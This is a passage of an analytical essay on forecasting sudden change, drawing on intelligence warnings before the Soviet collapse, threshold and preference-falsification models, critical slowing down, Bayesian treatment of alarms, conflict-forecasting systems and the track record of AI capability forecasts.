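The agencies had also misjudged Eastern Europe. In May 1988 they foresaw upheaval there but thought Gorbachev would use force as a last resort to preserve communist rule, when in fact he let it collapse.

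### The end of the union: partly warned

CIA analysts noticed the danger from nationalism earlier than Gorbachev did. In September 1989 they thought the Baltic republics might break away if he stayed in power and used little force. In November 1990 US intelligence agencies wrote that "the Soviet Union as we have known it is finished", though they considered a looser federation one possible outcome. In May 1991 the CIA expected a major shift of power to the republics within a year, unless a coup prevented it. By July the agencies thought the most likely outcomes were a voluntary union of republics under Gorbachev or a chaotic and violent break-up into many states.

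Instead the union broke up into 15 states, without the civil war that many had feared. In September 1991, after the coup had failed, the agencies declared the Soviet Union dead but still did not expect a complete breakup. According to Garthoff's history of the CIA's work, *Analyzing Soviet Politics and Foreign Policy*, they thought a loose confederation might replace it. Fischer believes that they gave too much weight to the economy and too little to nationalism. They also overlooked that Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, had a personal motive to abolish the Soviet Union, since this would remove his rival Gorbachev from power. On 8 December he and the leaders of Ukraine and Belarus agreed to abolish it.

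### The date: missed, except for the coup

When the analysts foresaw an event, they usually expected it to happen later than it did. In July 1991 they thought the Communist Party would probably lose power within five years, and it did within six months. Fischer finds that throughout the agencies' papers of 1989 to 1991, judgements that seemed alarmist at the time often looked too conservative within a year.

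CIA analysts did better on the coup. In April 1991 George Kolt, the head of the Office of Soviet Analysis, sent the White House a memorandum called "The Soviet Cauldron". He warned that military and security leaders were preparing to use force in politics, and doubted that a coup would succeed. Berkowitz and Richelson note that he also listed evidence: hardliners had spoken publicly of using the army to restore order, officers who favoured democracy had lost important posts, and the security forces had shown they could bring large numbers of troops into Moscow at short notice. Anyone who thought a coup unlikely would have had to explain why the hardliners were taking such risky steps.

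Gorbachev then planned to sign a treaty on 20 August that would hand many of his government's powers to the republics, which gave the hardliners a deadline. On 17 August the CIA told President George H. W. Bush in his daily brief that the hardliners might act before the signing. The hardliners detained Gorbachev the next day, and their coup failed within three days.

Bush and Robert Gates, his deputy national security adviser, later gave similar accounts of that briefing but interpreted it differently. Gates considered it a warning, because the CIA had already described the conditions for a coup and those conditions now held. Bush remarked that nobody had specific information on what might happen or when. Berkowitz points out that only the plotters could have supplied that information, and that Gorbachev did not have it either.

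The agencies could give strategic warning of both the coup and the end of the union, but tactical warning was possible only for the coup, because somebody was already planning it. A spy among the plotters might have learned the date they had chosen. As far as anyone knows, Yeltsin had not yet decided in August to end the union, so no spy could have learned that month when it would end.

### Outsiders who forecast the collapse

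Andrei Amalrik, a Soviet dissident, wrote the essay *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* in 1969. He described a ruling bureaucracy too rigid to do anything except preserve itself, and expected a long war with China to bring it down between 1980 and 1985. He predicted that Germany would reunite, Eastern Europe would break free and the non-Russian republics would secede. All three happened, though later than he expected and without a war with China. Amalrik also doubted that the regime could reform itself, but an attempt at reform set off the collapse.

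The French historian and demographer Emmanuel Todd published *La chute finale* (*The Final Fall*) in 1976. His best-known indicator was infant mortality, which in official figures had risen from 22.9 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 27.9 in 1974. The government then stopped publishing the figures. Todd took both the rise and the secrecy as signs that Soviet society was decaying, and predicted that the system would collapse in ten, twenty or thirty years. It collapsed after fifteen. He expected the planned economy to keep failing and the more prosperous countries of Eastern Europe to pull away, and those countries did leave first. Infant mortality was a less reliable sign. The demographers Barbara Anderson and Brian Silver argued in 1986 that part of the rise came from better recording of deaths, especially in Central Asia. By the late 1980s the published rate was falling again while the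 political crisis worsened.

In 1980, the American sociologist Randall Collins presented a forecast, published in 1986, that the Soviet Union would lose its empire over the following decades. He derived it from a general theory that states tend to expand if they have more people and wealth than their rivals, or enemies on fewer sides. If they expand too far, the cost of defending distant territory strains their resources until they begin to break up. Collins thought the Soviet Union had reached this point, with the United States, Western Europe, Japan and China all against it.

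The strain was real. American agencies estimated that defence took 15 to 17% of Soviet output by the mid-1980s (CIA, *Gorbachev's Economic Programs*, 1988). The empire also broke up from the outside in, as Collins's theory implies. But the theory would have fitted equally well if the Soviet Union had given up Eastern Europe and survived. It explains why a retreat was likely, but not why the whole state dissolved two years after the retreat began.

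Bernard Levin's column in *The Times* in September 1977, which Berkowitz lists among the early predictions, came closest to forecasting how the collapse would happen. Levin wrote that change would come without barricades or gunfire, as new men who had hidden their real views rose through the party into the leadership. He set the date as 14 July 1989, the bicentenary of the storming of the Bastille, for neatness. His forecast fairly describes how Gorbachev came to power and what followed, except that Gorbachev wanted to save the system. Levin had no particular evidence that such men existed.

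### What were these forecasts worth?

Judging these forecasters also requires counting the people who were wrong. *A Test of the News*, by Walter Lippmann and Charles Merz, found in 1920 that *The New York Times* had stated 91 times in two years that the Bolshevik government had fallen or was about to fall. In January 1948 CIA analysts speculated that the regime might rapidly disintegrate without Stalin if it also faced enough trouble at home and abroad. The regime survived his death in 1953.

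Forecasts of stability failed too. According to Garthoff, Gates, then the CIA's deputy director, wrote in November 1987 that Gorbachev would probably still be in power long after his adversaries had left the scene. Gorbachev resigned four years later. Amalrik, Todd and Collins are famous today because the collapse happened. Nobody has a complete list of forecasts of either kind, so nobody can calculate how often people who predicted a Soviet collapse were right.

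A few correct forecasts can be misleading, because someone who knows nothing about a country can make them by repeating the same prediction every year. Suppose someone had predicted every New Year's Day from 1923 to 1991 that the Soviet Union would collapse within five years. They would have been right five times, from 1987 to 1991, and wrong 64 times. An equally ignorant person who predicted each year that it would survive for five more years would have been right 64 times but would have missed the collapse.

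A forecast with no date can never fail, because its author can always say that the event has not happened yet. With a dated forecast, the credit should depend on how easily a guess would have succeeded. If a state has a 1% chance of collapsing in any given year, its chance of collapsing within *n* years is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is about 5% for five years, 26% for thirty and 39% for fifty. On that assumption, someone who simply guessed that the Soviet Union would fall within thirty years, Todd's outer limit, had about one chance in four of being right. Amalrik chose a period of about five years, which a guess would hit only one time in twenty. He took a much greater risk, and he missed.

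A forecaster who names a mechanism gives readers something else to check. By 1980 Amalrik's readers could see that there was no war with China, and could have lowered their confidence in the rest of his argument. A forecaster can also be right about the eventual outcome and still misread events as they unfold. Garthoff reports that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, recalled his aide William Odom foreseeing in the late 1970s that internal problems could bring down the Soviet Union by the end of the century. Yet in November 1987 Odom, by then director of the National Security Agency, dissented from a joint estimate that took Gorbachev's reforms seriously. He argued that Gorbachev was mainly purging the party and would either provoke a backlash or, more likely, sink back into the immobility of the 1970s.

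An undated forecast is therefore almost no evidence of its author's skill, but it can still be useful if it persuades someone to prepare. In September 1989, partly because of the CIA's warnings, Gates asked Condoleezza Rice, the White House's director for Soviet affairs, to lead a secret group to plan for a Soviet collapse. The group could start work without knowing when the collapse would happen.

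### Why did Washington keep backing Gorbachev?

The Bush administration publicly supported Gorbachev to the end. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, told Berkowitz and Richelson that he recalled no warning precise enough to act on, and that any such warning must have been "lost in the fog" of daily information. Gates disagreed. Besides the planning group, he cited two memos he had sent Bush in the summer of 1990. In one, he passed on the CIA's warnings and compared Gorbachev to Moses, who led his people towards the promised land but did not reach it. In the other, he advised the administration to stop disparaging Yeltsin because it would eventually have to negotiate with him.

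Other officials said they had known that Gorbachev would probably fall, and had tried to get as much from him as they could before he did. Gorbachev had accepted a united Germany in NATO and gone along with the war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and he signed a treaty to cut strategic nuclear weapons less than three weeks before the coup. If he was unlikely to last, that was a reason to complete agreements quickly, in the hope that his successors would keep them.

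The officials also saw no good alternative to backing Gorbachev. Yeltsin had made a poor impression on a visit to the United States in 1989, and Scowcroft said he did not know what "moving towards" him would mean in practice. Robert Blackwell, the senior intelligence officer for the Soviet Union, recalled that people in the administration feared undermining Gorbachev would lead to a successful coup rather than bring Yeltsin to power. On 19 August 1991, during the coup, Bush wrote in his diary that it "totally vindicates" his policy, because abandoning Gorbachev would have brought a far worse crackdown. Nobody can test that claim, but it shows he did not think an earlier warning would have changed his mind.

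Berkowitz and Richelson conclude that any failure was one of policy rather than intelligence, and that even the policy may have been sound. Their argument is convincing for the period when Gorbachev was still making concessions that a successor might have refused, but less so for the summer of 1991, when the CIA had already warned that power was moving to the republics. In early August Bush went to Kyiv and warned Ukrainians about the dangers of nationalism. On 1 December more than 90% of those who voted in Ukraine chose independence.

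## Why do stable-looking systems change suddenly, and do they give signs first?

The speed of the Shah's fall surprised even Khomeini, who replaced him. In the spring of 1978 Khomeini told close associates that the Shah would quell the unrest, according to *Sparks and prairie fires*, by the economist Timur Kuran (1989). Khomeini had every reason to want an accurate forecast, so Washington's ignorance of Iran cannot be the whole explanation for the surprise. Another explanation, suggested by sociologists and economists, is that when people watch each other before acting, a tiny difference between two populations can decide whether anything happens at all. Ecologists and climate scientists have a more hopeful theory that some systems recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach a tipping point, and that careful measurement can reveal this in advance.

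### One person's threshold

Workers deciding whether to strike look at how many colleagues have already committed, because an employer can easily punish a handful of strikers. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person joins in. A teacher without tenure would probably have a higher threshold than one with it.

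Suppose each person in a crowd of 100 has a threshold, the number of people who must already be rioting before they will join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody else would join.

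The average threshold is 49.5 in the first crowd and 49.51 in the second. A poll of how people were behaving an hour before the first window broke would have shown no rioters in either crowd. A poll of what they were willing to do would have distinguished the crowds only if it included the one person who differed. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would afterwards describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them.

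The general rule is

r(t+1) = F(r(t)),

where r(t) is the share of people acting at time t, and F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. If 60% have joined by now, everyone with a threshold of 60% or less will be taking part in the next round. The process stops when r and F(r) are equal.

The sudden jump also occurs when the thresholds are less neatly arranged. Granovetter tried a bell-shaped distribution with an average threshold of 25 and varied only its spread. As the standard deviation increased to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, but just beyond that point it jumped to nearly 100. Chance matters too. If 1% of a city's people have each threshold from 0 to 99%, and crowds of 100 form at random, more than half of the crowds will produce no rioters or only one, because they happen to have nobody with a threshold of 0 or nobody with a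 threshold of 1. The same city can therefore have a riot one day after having none the day before, even if nobody's opinions have changed.

### What people say and what they think

Kuran used a similar model to explain why a hated government can look secure. In his version, people taking a public position weigh the reputation they gain by siding with a popular cause against the discomfort of saying something they do not believe. They ignore the effect on the country, since one person's stand will hardly change it. If the opposition looks weak, many people who privately want it to win will publicly support the government. This preference falsification misleads the government, foreign observers, and the other people who are hiding the same opinion.

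Two of his examples look equally stable, but one is easier to tip. In both, nobody publicly supports the opposition, and private opinion is the same. In the first, the tipping point is at 50%. If people came to expect 40% support for the opposition, too few would find it worth speaking up, and support would fall back to zero. If they expected 60%, support would rise and settle at 80%. In the second, the opposition is better able to reward its supporters, so people lose less by dissenting. An expectation of just over 20% would be enough to bring everyone over.

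Kuran measures a society's "revolutionary potential" as the size of the possible jump minus the push needed to start it. This gives 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 in the first example and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 in the second. If dissent became easier still, the calm state would stop being stable and no push would be needed.

An observer who accepts this model should look for measures of private opinion and for changes in how risky it is to speak openly. In the model, the risk matters more, because growing private discontent can prepare a revolution but cannot start one by itself. Kuran cites research by David Snyder and Charles Tilly, who found no correlation between mass discontent and collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960. He also points out that both the French and the Iranian revolutions came after repression had eased. The Shah, for instance, had given the press more freedom and opened some military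 trials to the public.

The historical evidence is thin, though. Kuran chose the revolutions of 1789, 1917 and 1979 because they had surprised everyone. Many governments must have relaxed their controls without being overthrown, and he does not count them. A fall in the risk of speaking openly may precede most surprise revolutions, but nobody knows how often it is a false alarm.

### Can anyone measure the hidden pressure?

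The timing of revolutions like this is hard to predict because a minor event can trigger them. Kuran recounts that early in 1917 Lenin, then in Switzerland, predicted that people of his age would die before the revolution came. On 23 February, food queues, off-duty soldiers, 20,000 locked-out workers and a Women's Day march happened to fill the streets of Petrograd at the same time. The crowd brought down the Tsar within four days, partly because the troops in the capital were raw recruits who refused to control it. To predict the timing, even someone who knew Russian opinion perfectly that January would also have had to foresee who would be in the streets that day.

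A published forecast can also change what it predicts. If a respected institute announced that a government was about to fall, the announcement might embolden the opposition or prompt the government to act in time. In *Now out of Never* (1991), which applies the theory to Eastern Europe in 1989, Kuran predicted that revolutions would go on surprising the world.

But pressure for change can be measurable even when the timing of an event is impossible to predict. Several communist governments polled their own citizens and kept the results secret. According to the notes to *Now out of Never*, every issue of the Czechoslovak government's bulletin on public opinion carried a reminder to researchers not to show it even to friends. Other evidence was public, including surveys printed in an American magazine in 1983 suggesting how people in five Eastern European countries would vote if they could.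 Such figures could have supported a strategic warning that these governments had little real backing, but they could not have shown that the collapse would come in the autumn of 1989.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives another reason to measure private opinion. In Granovetter's model, someone with a threshold of 20 always joins at 20 and never at 19. Macy and Evtushenko let their simulated people make mistakes about 3% of the time on average, and drew groups of 100 from a population at Granovetter's critical point. Without mistakes, nearly everyone ended up taking part in a quarter of the groups, and the rest failed. With mistakes, nearly everyone in every group was taking part within 25 rounds, because someone eventually joined before their threshold was reached and filled the gap.

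If real people are similarly erratic, the average opinion in a large group that strongly wants to act predicts the eventual outcome better than Granovetter's example suggests. It still does not predict when the group will act, because a round in the simulation has no fixed length in days. Groups of ten remained almost as unpredictable as before. Mistakes also occasionally set off unexpected cascades in groups with only a weak interest in acting.

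However, people may have no settled private opinion to measure. Kurzman (2011), in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?*, restates the objection, drawn from the Iranian case, that people's guesses about each other keep shifting. This is a good reason not to rely on one old survey, and to ask people what they expect their neighbours or colleagues to do as well as what they think themselves. If 70% privately want a change and most of them believe that only 20% do, a single public event could correct their mistake.

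### Critical slowing down

Suppose a ball sits at the bottom of a bowl and somebody keeps nudging it. In a steep bowl, it rolls back quickly. If the bowl gradually flattens, the ball takes longer to return, and the next nudge often arrives before it has settled. Its position therefore varies more, and each position resembles the previous one more closely. When the bowl is almost flat on one side, a small nudge can send the ball out.

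Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, reviewed the evidence that lakes, climates and other complex systems behave in this way, which scientists call critical slowing down. The simplest version of the mathematics is

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise,

where x is the distance from the resting point and *a* is the fraction of that distance left one step later. The correlation between one reading and the next, known as the autocorrelation, also equals *a*. If the noise has standard deviation *s*, the variance of x is

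s²/(1 − a²).

With *a* = 0.5, the variance is s²/0.75, or 1.33s², and only 3% of a shock remains after five steps. With *a* = 0.9, the variance is s²/0.19, or 5.26s², and 59% of the shock remains. This increase in *a* roughly quadruples the variance and doubles the typical swing, although the shocks are no bigger. As *a* approaches 1, the variance grows without limit.

The threshold model can behave the same way. If people can drop out as well as join, *a* is the slope of F at the point where the number of participants settles. The table gives *a* for Granovetter's crowd of 100 people, whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25.

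| Standard deviation of thresholds | Number acting once the process settles | Fraction of a small disturbance left one round later (*a*) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 11 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 12.2 | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| 12.5 | nearly 100 | close to 0 |

Near the tipping point, a small protest takes longer to die down, which is a warning sign even while the crowd looks calm. The sign is faint because it shows up in the behaviour of only about five people in 100. It also appears only if the thresholds change gradually. A scandal or a new law that lowered everybody's threshold overnight would take the crowd past the tipping point without any period of slow recovery.

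Some evidence for critical slowing down comes from experiments. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes one in which researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reports that laboratory experiments on yeast and cyanobacteria also found slower recovery near a tipping point. In all these cases, however, the researchers already had good reason to think the system had a tipping point and were slowly pushing the system towards it.

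### When the signal fails

Slowing down gives no warning when one large shock causes the change. Scheffer and colleagues acknowledge that a rare extreme event can tip a system that was no closer to its threshold than usual, and that a fast, permanent change in outside conditions gives no sign beforehand. Some systems also collapse without warning after a gradual change. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model of a prey population in which the variance falls as extinction approaches, when the expected signal is a rise. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found collapses without warning even in fairly simple models. They add that predicting whether a signal will appear takes detailed knowledge of the system, which researchers often acquire only after the collapse.

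The signal can also appear when no collapse is coming. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show it. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* found no critical slowing down before stock market crashes. It did find that prices became more variable before every known crash, but the same strong rise in variability occurred seven times without a crash.

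A stricter alarm gives fewer false signals but misses more collapses. In tests on collapsing populations, *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse* reports that a loose alarm threshold gave up to 16 days' notice, with false positives above 50%. A threshold twice as strict cut false positives to about 10% and caught up to 65% of the collapses. If the 65% is a hit rate and the 10% a false alarm rate, the stricter alarm is at most about 6.5 times as likely to sound when a collapse is coming as when none is. Where one population in 20 is about to collapse, an alarm would then raise the probability of collapse from 5% to at most about 25%.

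Studies of famous past collapses probably make the method look better than it is. Among 1,000 lakes that are not moving towards a tipping point, each still has a small chance of being tipped over by a run of bad luck. In the few that tip, the last readings will usually drift towards the edge, which raises both the variance and the autocorrelation. A researcher who examined only those lakes would mistake these increases for a warning signal. Boettiger and Hastings demonstrated this bias with simulations in 2012. It weakens one of the most striking results that Scheffer and colleagues cite, a rise in autocorrelation before each of eight abrupt climate changes, because all eight were already known to have happened. Someone watching a live system lacks this hindsight. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* points out that a wildlife manager does not know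 which populations are about to crash.

Finally, the method needs long records. The standard error of an estimate of *a* from *n* readings is approximately √((1 − a²)/n). If the true value is 0.5, twelve readings give a 95% range from about 0 to 1, which is too wide to distinguish a stable system from one close to sudden change. A hundred readings narrow the range to about 0.33 to 0.67.

### Which AI regimes fit the models?

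Staff opinion inside an AI company fits the threshold model well. An employee deciding whether to sign a letter or resign sees how many colleagues have already done so, and runs less risk in a larger group. A company can measure private opinion with anonymous surveys, but outsiders rarely see the results. Outsiders can more easily find out how risky it is for employees to speak openly, for example whether contracts forbid former employees to criticise the company and whether the law protects people who report dangers. If Macy and Evtushenko are right, average opinion should predict the behaviour of a staff of several thousand better than that of a board with fewer than ten members.

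Company leaders may watch each other in the same way. Four of them endorsed a slower pace within nine hours in September 2026. This could have been a cascade, in which each statement made the next one safer, but the leaders could also have agreed beforehand or reacted separately to the same news. The order of the statements does not show which happened, and a group of four is too small for the model to predict much.

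The cascade model fits a policy consensus that depends on many people who could each openly dissent, such as legislators who privately doubt their party's position on AI. Polls of voters are a poor guide to what those legislators think, and few legislators would answer a survey candidly. The model is of little use when one person can change the policy alone, as President Trump did when he revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

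Critical slowing down is much harder to apply. Staff opinion might have a resting point that it returns to after a controversy, but a company that surveyed staff every quarter would need 25 years to collect 100 readings. Weekly surveys would take about two years, during which new models, owners or laws could move the resting point. The company could instead measure recovery directly, by comparing how long staff confidence takes to return after each of several small upsets. That requires fewer readings, but the upsets have to be alike, and only insiders could do it.

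Capability growth does not fit either model. One model describes decisions about whether to join others, and benchmark scores are not the result of such decisions. The other requires a resting point that the system returns to, which a capability index that rises every year does not have. Researchers could study how far each new AI model falls above or below the trend, but leading models arrive at irregular intervals and there have been too few to estimate an autocorrelation precisely. There is also no clear theoretical reason to expect those deviations to last longer before growth speeds up.

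## How often do warnings and forecasts of sudden change prove right?

Without a theory of what precedes a jump in AI capabilities, observers have to judge warnings by their track record, which is easy to misread when the events are rare. If 1,000 countries each have a 2% chance of political upheaval in the coming year, about 20 will have one. A warning system that flags 80% of those countries and wrongly flags 20% of the rest will raise about 16 correct alarms and 196 false ones, so only about 7.5% of its alarms will be right.

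The system is still useful. It catches 16 upheavals by flagging 212 countries, while picking 212 at random would catch about four, and an unflagged country has only a 0.5% chance of an upheaval. But only 16 of the 212 alarms prove right, and an official who hears that the system is "80% accurate" may well expect four in five to do so.

### Bayes' rule and the second alarm

Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation. Stated in odds, it is

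odds after an alarm = odds before it × likelihood ratio,

where the odds are the probability of a break divided by the probability of no break. In the example, the odds start at 2 to 98 and the likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4. The alarm raises the odds to 8 to 98, which is 7.5% again.

In an invented AI example, a company has a 5% chance each quarter of abruptly rewriting its safety rules. A burst of senior resignations comes before 80% of these rewrites and also occurs in 10% of quarters without one. The likelihood ratio is 8, so a burst of resignations raises the odds of a rewrite from 5:95 to 40:95, a probability of about 30%. A second, independent indicator with the same likelihood ratio raises the probability to about 77%.

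The second alarm has this effect only if it is independent of the first, which means that a false alarm from one indicator does not make a false alarm from the other more likely, and a hit from one does not make a hit from the other more likely. A newspaper article about the resignations would appear whenever the resignations did, so it adds no evidence. Many real indicators are partly independent. Suppose the second indicator is a staff petition, and a quarrel over pay can cause both resignations and a petition. If a petition follows 90% of the true resignation alarms and 40% of the false ones, its likelihood ratio once people have resigned is 90/40, or 2.25.

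| What the observer has seen | Chance of a break this quarter |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% |
| The resignations | 30% |
| The resignations, then an article about them | 30% |
| The resignations, then a petition with partly the same causes | 49% |
| The resignations, then an independent alarm | 77% |
| The resignations, while the independent indicator stays silent | 9% |

This kind of dependence affects real AI forecasts. Many of them concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Sarma and colleagues report that the AGI dates from expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved earlier, and argue that agreement between independent methods strengthens the signal. It does to some extent, but the people who answer surveys also read about the new AI models that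 move the markets, so the three shifts are weaker evidence than three independent shifts would be.

Nobody could know the error rates in the invented case that precisely, either. There were only 16 quarters from the start of 2023 to the end of 2026. If 15 of them were quiet and an indicator gave no false alarms in those 15, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 18%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, the resignations would raise the chance of a break to 19% rather than 30%.

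### The Political Instability Task Force

Political scientists have far more cases to learn from. The CIA has funded a group of academics, the Political Instability Task Force, to forecast civil wars, genocides and the collapse or overthrow of governments. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) identified 141 such episodes between 1955 and 2003. An episode began in only 1.9% of the roughly 7,500 country-years (one country observed for one year) in the data.

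The researchers expected to need a complicated model, but their final model used only four variables to forecast instability two years ahead: the type of political system, infant mortality, whether at least four neighbouring states had armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminated severely against a minority. The type of political system mattered most. Other things being equal, the odds of instability were more than 30 times higher in partial democracies with bitterly polarised factions than in full autocracies. Income, inequality, ethnic diversity and oil exports added nothing significant once these four variables were in the model.

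To build the model, Goldstone and colleagues compared each onset of instability with three stable countries from the same region and year. They set the alarm threshold so that missed onsets and false alarms had equal rates, and the model classified just over 80% of both the onsets and the stable cases correctly. Of the tenth of cases with the highest risk scores, 87% were followed by instability. But onsets made up one in four cases in the sample, compared with about one in fifty worldwide.

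They then tested the model on nearly every country for 1995 to 2004, using only earlier data to set the weights of the variables. There were 21 onsets in 1,246 country-years. An analyst who had flagged the riskiest fifth would have caught 18 of them and raised 233 false alarms, so about 7% of the alarms would have been right. Flagging only the riskiest tenth would have raised that share to about 11%, still far below the 87% in the matched sample. The share was lower because onsets were much rarer than in the matched sample. The model was no worse at telling countries apart, with a hit rate of 86% and a false alarm rate of 19%.

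Some of the false alarms were early. Goldstone and colleagues estimate that almost half of the countries entering the riskiest tenth suffer instability within five years, and nearly 70% within ten. The model was almost as accurate four years ahead (75%) as two years ahead. It is therefore good for strategic warning, because it can identify fragile countries, but it is little help in predicting when they will become unstable.

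The test was not entirely blind, because the researchers had chosen the four variables using data up to 2003. In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found that the model predicted best in the decade used for the test and relatively poorly afterwards. The Arab uprisings of 2011 explained only part of the decline. They took place in autocracies, whereas the model's strongest danger sign is a divided partial democracy. Bowlsby and colleagues also found similar problems in models of civil war and nonviolent protest, and they conclude that the causes of instability change over time. If so, an indicator's error rates can go out of date even when researchers measured them well.

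Other tools did no better on the uprisings. Margolis (2012), in *Estimating State Instability*, checked how four widely used indices ranked Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Syria between 2007 and 2010. These indices describe current weakness and do not claim to predict. Even so, the Failed States Index put 118 countries at greater risk than Tunisia in 2010, the year its uprising began. It put 36 countries at greater risk than Egypt in 2007 and 49 in 2010, so Egypt appeared to be getting safer. Margolis also complains that the countries at the top of such lists are no surprise, because officials don't need a model to know that Somalia is fragile.

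### Ongoing wars are easier to forecast than new ones

Newer systems have much more data and make monthly forecasts, but new conflicts are still the hardest to predict. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2021) counts any month with a death from armed conflict as a month of conflict. Just after a conflict ends, the risk that it will restart is close to 40%, and almost 90% of outbreaks come within two years of the previous one. After ten peaceful years, a country's risk is about 0.2% a month. An alarm with a likelihood ratio of 8 would raise that to only 1.6%.

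A forecasting model's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen month before an outbreak of violence above a randomly chosen quiet month. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. A model that used only the time since each country's last violence scored 0.92 overall, but 0.53 on countries with ten years of peace, which is about the same as guessing. Most of its success came from identifying countries that had recently been at war.

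News articles gave better results. One program sorted more than four million articles into 30 topics, and another learned which mixtures of topics came before violence. Before outbreaks in peaceful countries, newspapers wrote almost twice as much as usual about terrorism and less about subjects such as trade. With this information, the score for those countries rose from 0.53 to 0.79, but the score for all countries stayed at 0.92. The overall score alone would not have shown the improvement in peaceful countries, where a warning is most useful.

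A model can have a high score of this kind and still raise many false alarms. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) describes a model that uses only past patterns of violence. It scores 0.93, but its average precision, which summarises the share of alarms that are right across different thresholds, is only 0.27. The model still nearly matches the best version of ViEWS, a large forecasting system run by Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo.

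The ViEWS team has also run public contests, which require researchers to submit forecasts before the events happen. In the first contest, researchers had to predict changes in the number of deaths. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that most entries did worse on common measures than a rule that always predicted no change. Two years earlier, *The Results of a Prediction Competition* (Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre, 2022) had been more optimistic. It reported that models could beat a baseline and that a combination of all the entries did significantly better than the average entry, but that sophisticated models still missed outbreaks and sudden escalations.

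Since then the models have improved. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) found that both ViEWS and a newer model clearly beat the no-change rule on nearly every measure. In the second contest, the models described in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) came first among the forecasts for small areas, judged against what happened after entries were submitted. ViEWS also identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024, according to ReliefWeb's *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026* (2025), but wars tend to continue, so the previous year's list would probably have done well too.

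The second contest asked for a range of outcomes with probabilities, because a single best guess leaves out the cases that matter most. If a district has a 1% chance of a massacre with 120 deaths, and otherwise none, the most likely number of deaths is zero and the average is 1.2. A reader given either number would not know that a massacre was possible. Similarly, a forecaster who expects steady growth in AI may also see a 5% chance that growth will double, but will report that only if asked.

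Whether to act on a small probability depends on what the action costs and how well it works. If a measure would fully prevent the harm, an alarm with a 7.5% chance of being right justifies it when the harm would cost at least about 13 times as much as the measure. If the measure works only half the time, the harm has to cost about 27 times as much. In Mueller and Rauh's framework, a sensible government intervenes in fewer places, those with the highest risk, when forecasts are less precise or remedies are less effective.

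### How well have people forecast AI?

Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, predict politics about as accurately as the Task Force's statistical model, according to slides by the consultancy Parus Analytics. They have done less well at forecasting AI.

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four AI benchmarks. For June 2022, the forecasters expected about 13% on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, but the best model scored about 50%. They expected 57% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the best score was about 68%. Their forecast for a test of recognising actions in videos was slightly too low. They were too optimistic about a test of whether image classifiers can cope with deliberately distorted pictures, forecasting 70% when the best score was about 67%.

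In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters to forecast risks to humanity. They also estimated when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The median superforecaster predicted 2035 and the median expert 2030. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

AI then moved on to research problems, which are much harder because nobody knows the answer. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample takes little time to verify. Both disproofs came years before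 most superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had expected AI to win a school contest. They badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, and the experts did only somewhat better.

Famous successes can still make the models seem more reliable than they are. In October 2026 OpenAI published solutions to, or progress on, 372 of the roughly 4,000 mathematical problems it had given its model, or about one in eleven. That is remarkable for open problems, but someone who had read only about the successes would greatly overestimate the chance that the next attempt would succeed.

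Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. The record supports this for mathematics and general knowledge, but the underestimates are not independent. If general progress is faster than forecasters assumed, AI systems will exceed forecasts on MATH, MMLU and the Olympiad at about the same time. Three such misses may reflect a single mistake, and they are weaker evidence of a lasting bias than three misses on unrelated subjects would be.

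Some well-known forecasts have also overestimated AI progress. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's models, advised people to stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still employ radiologists. Both predictions were about whole jobs, whereas the largest underestimates were about tests with clear right answers. Two examples can't establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to adjust every AI forecast in the same direction.

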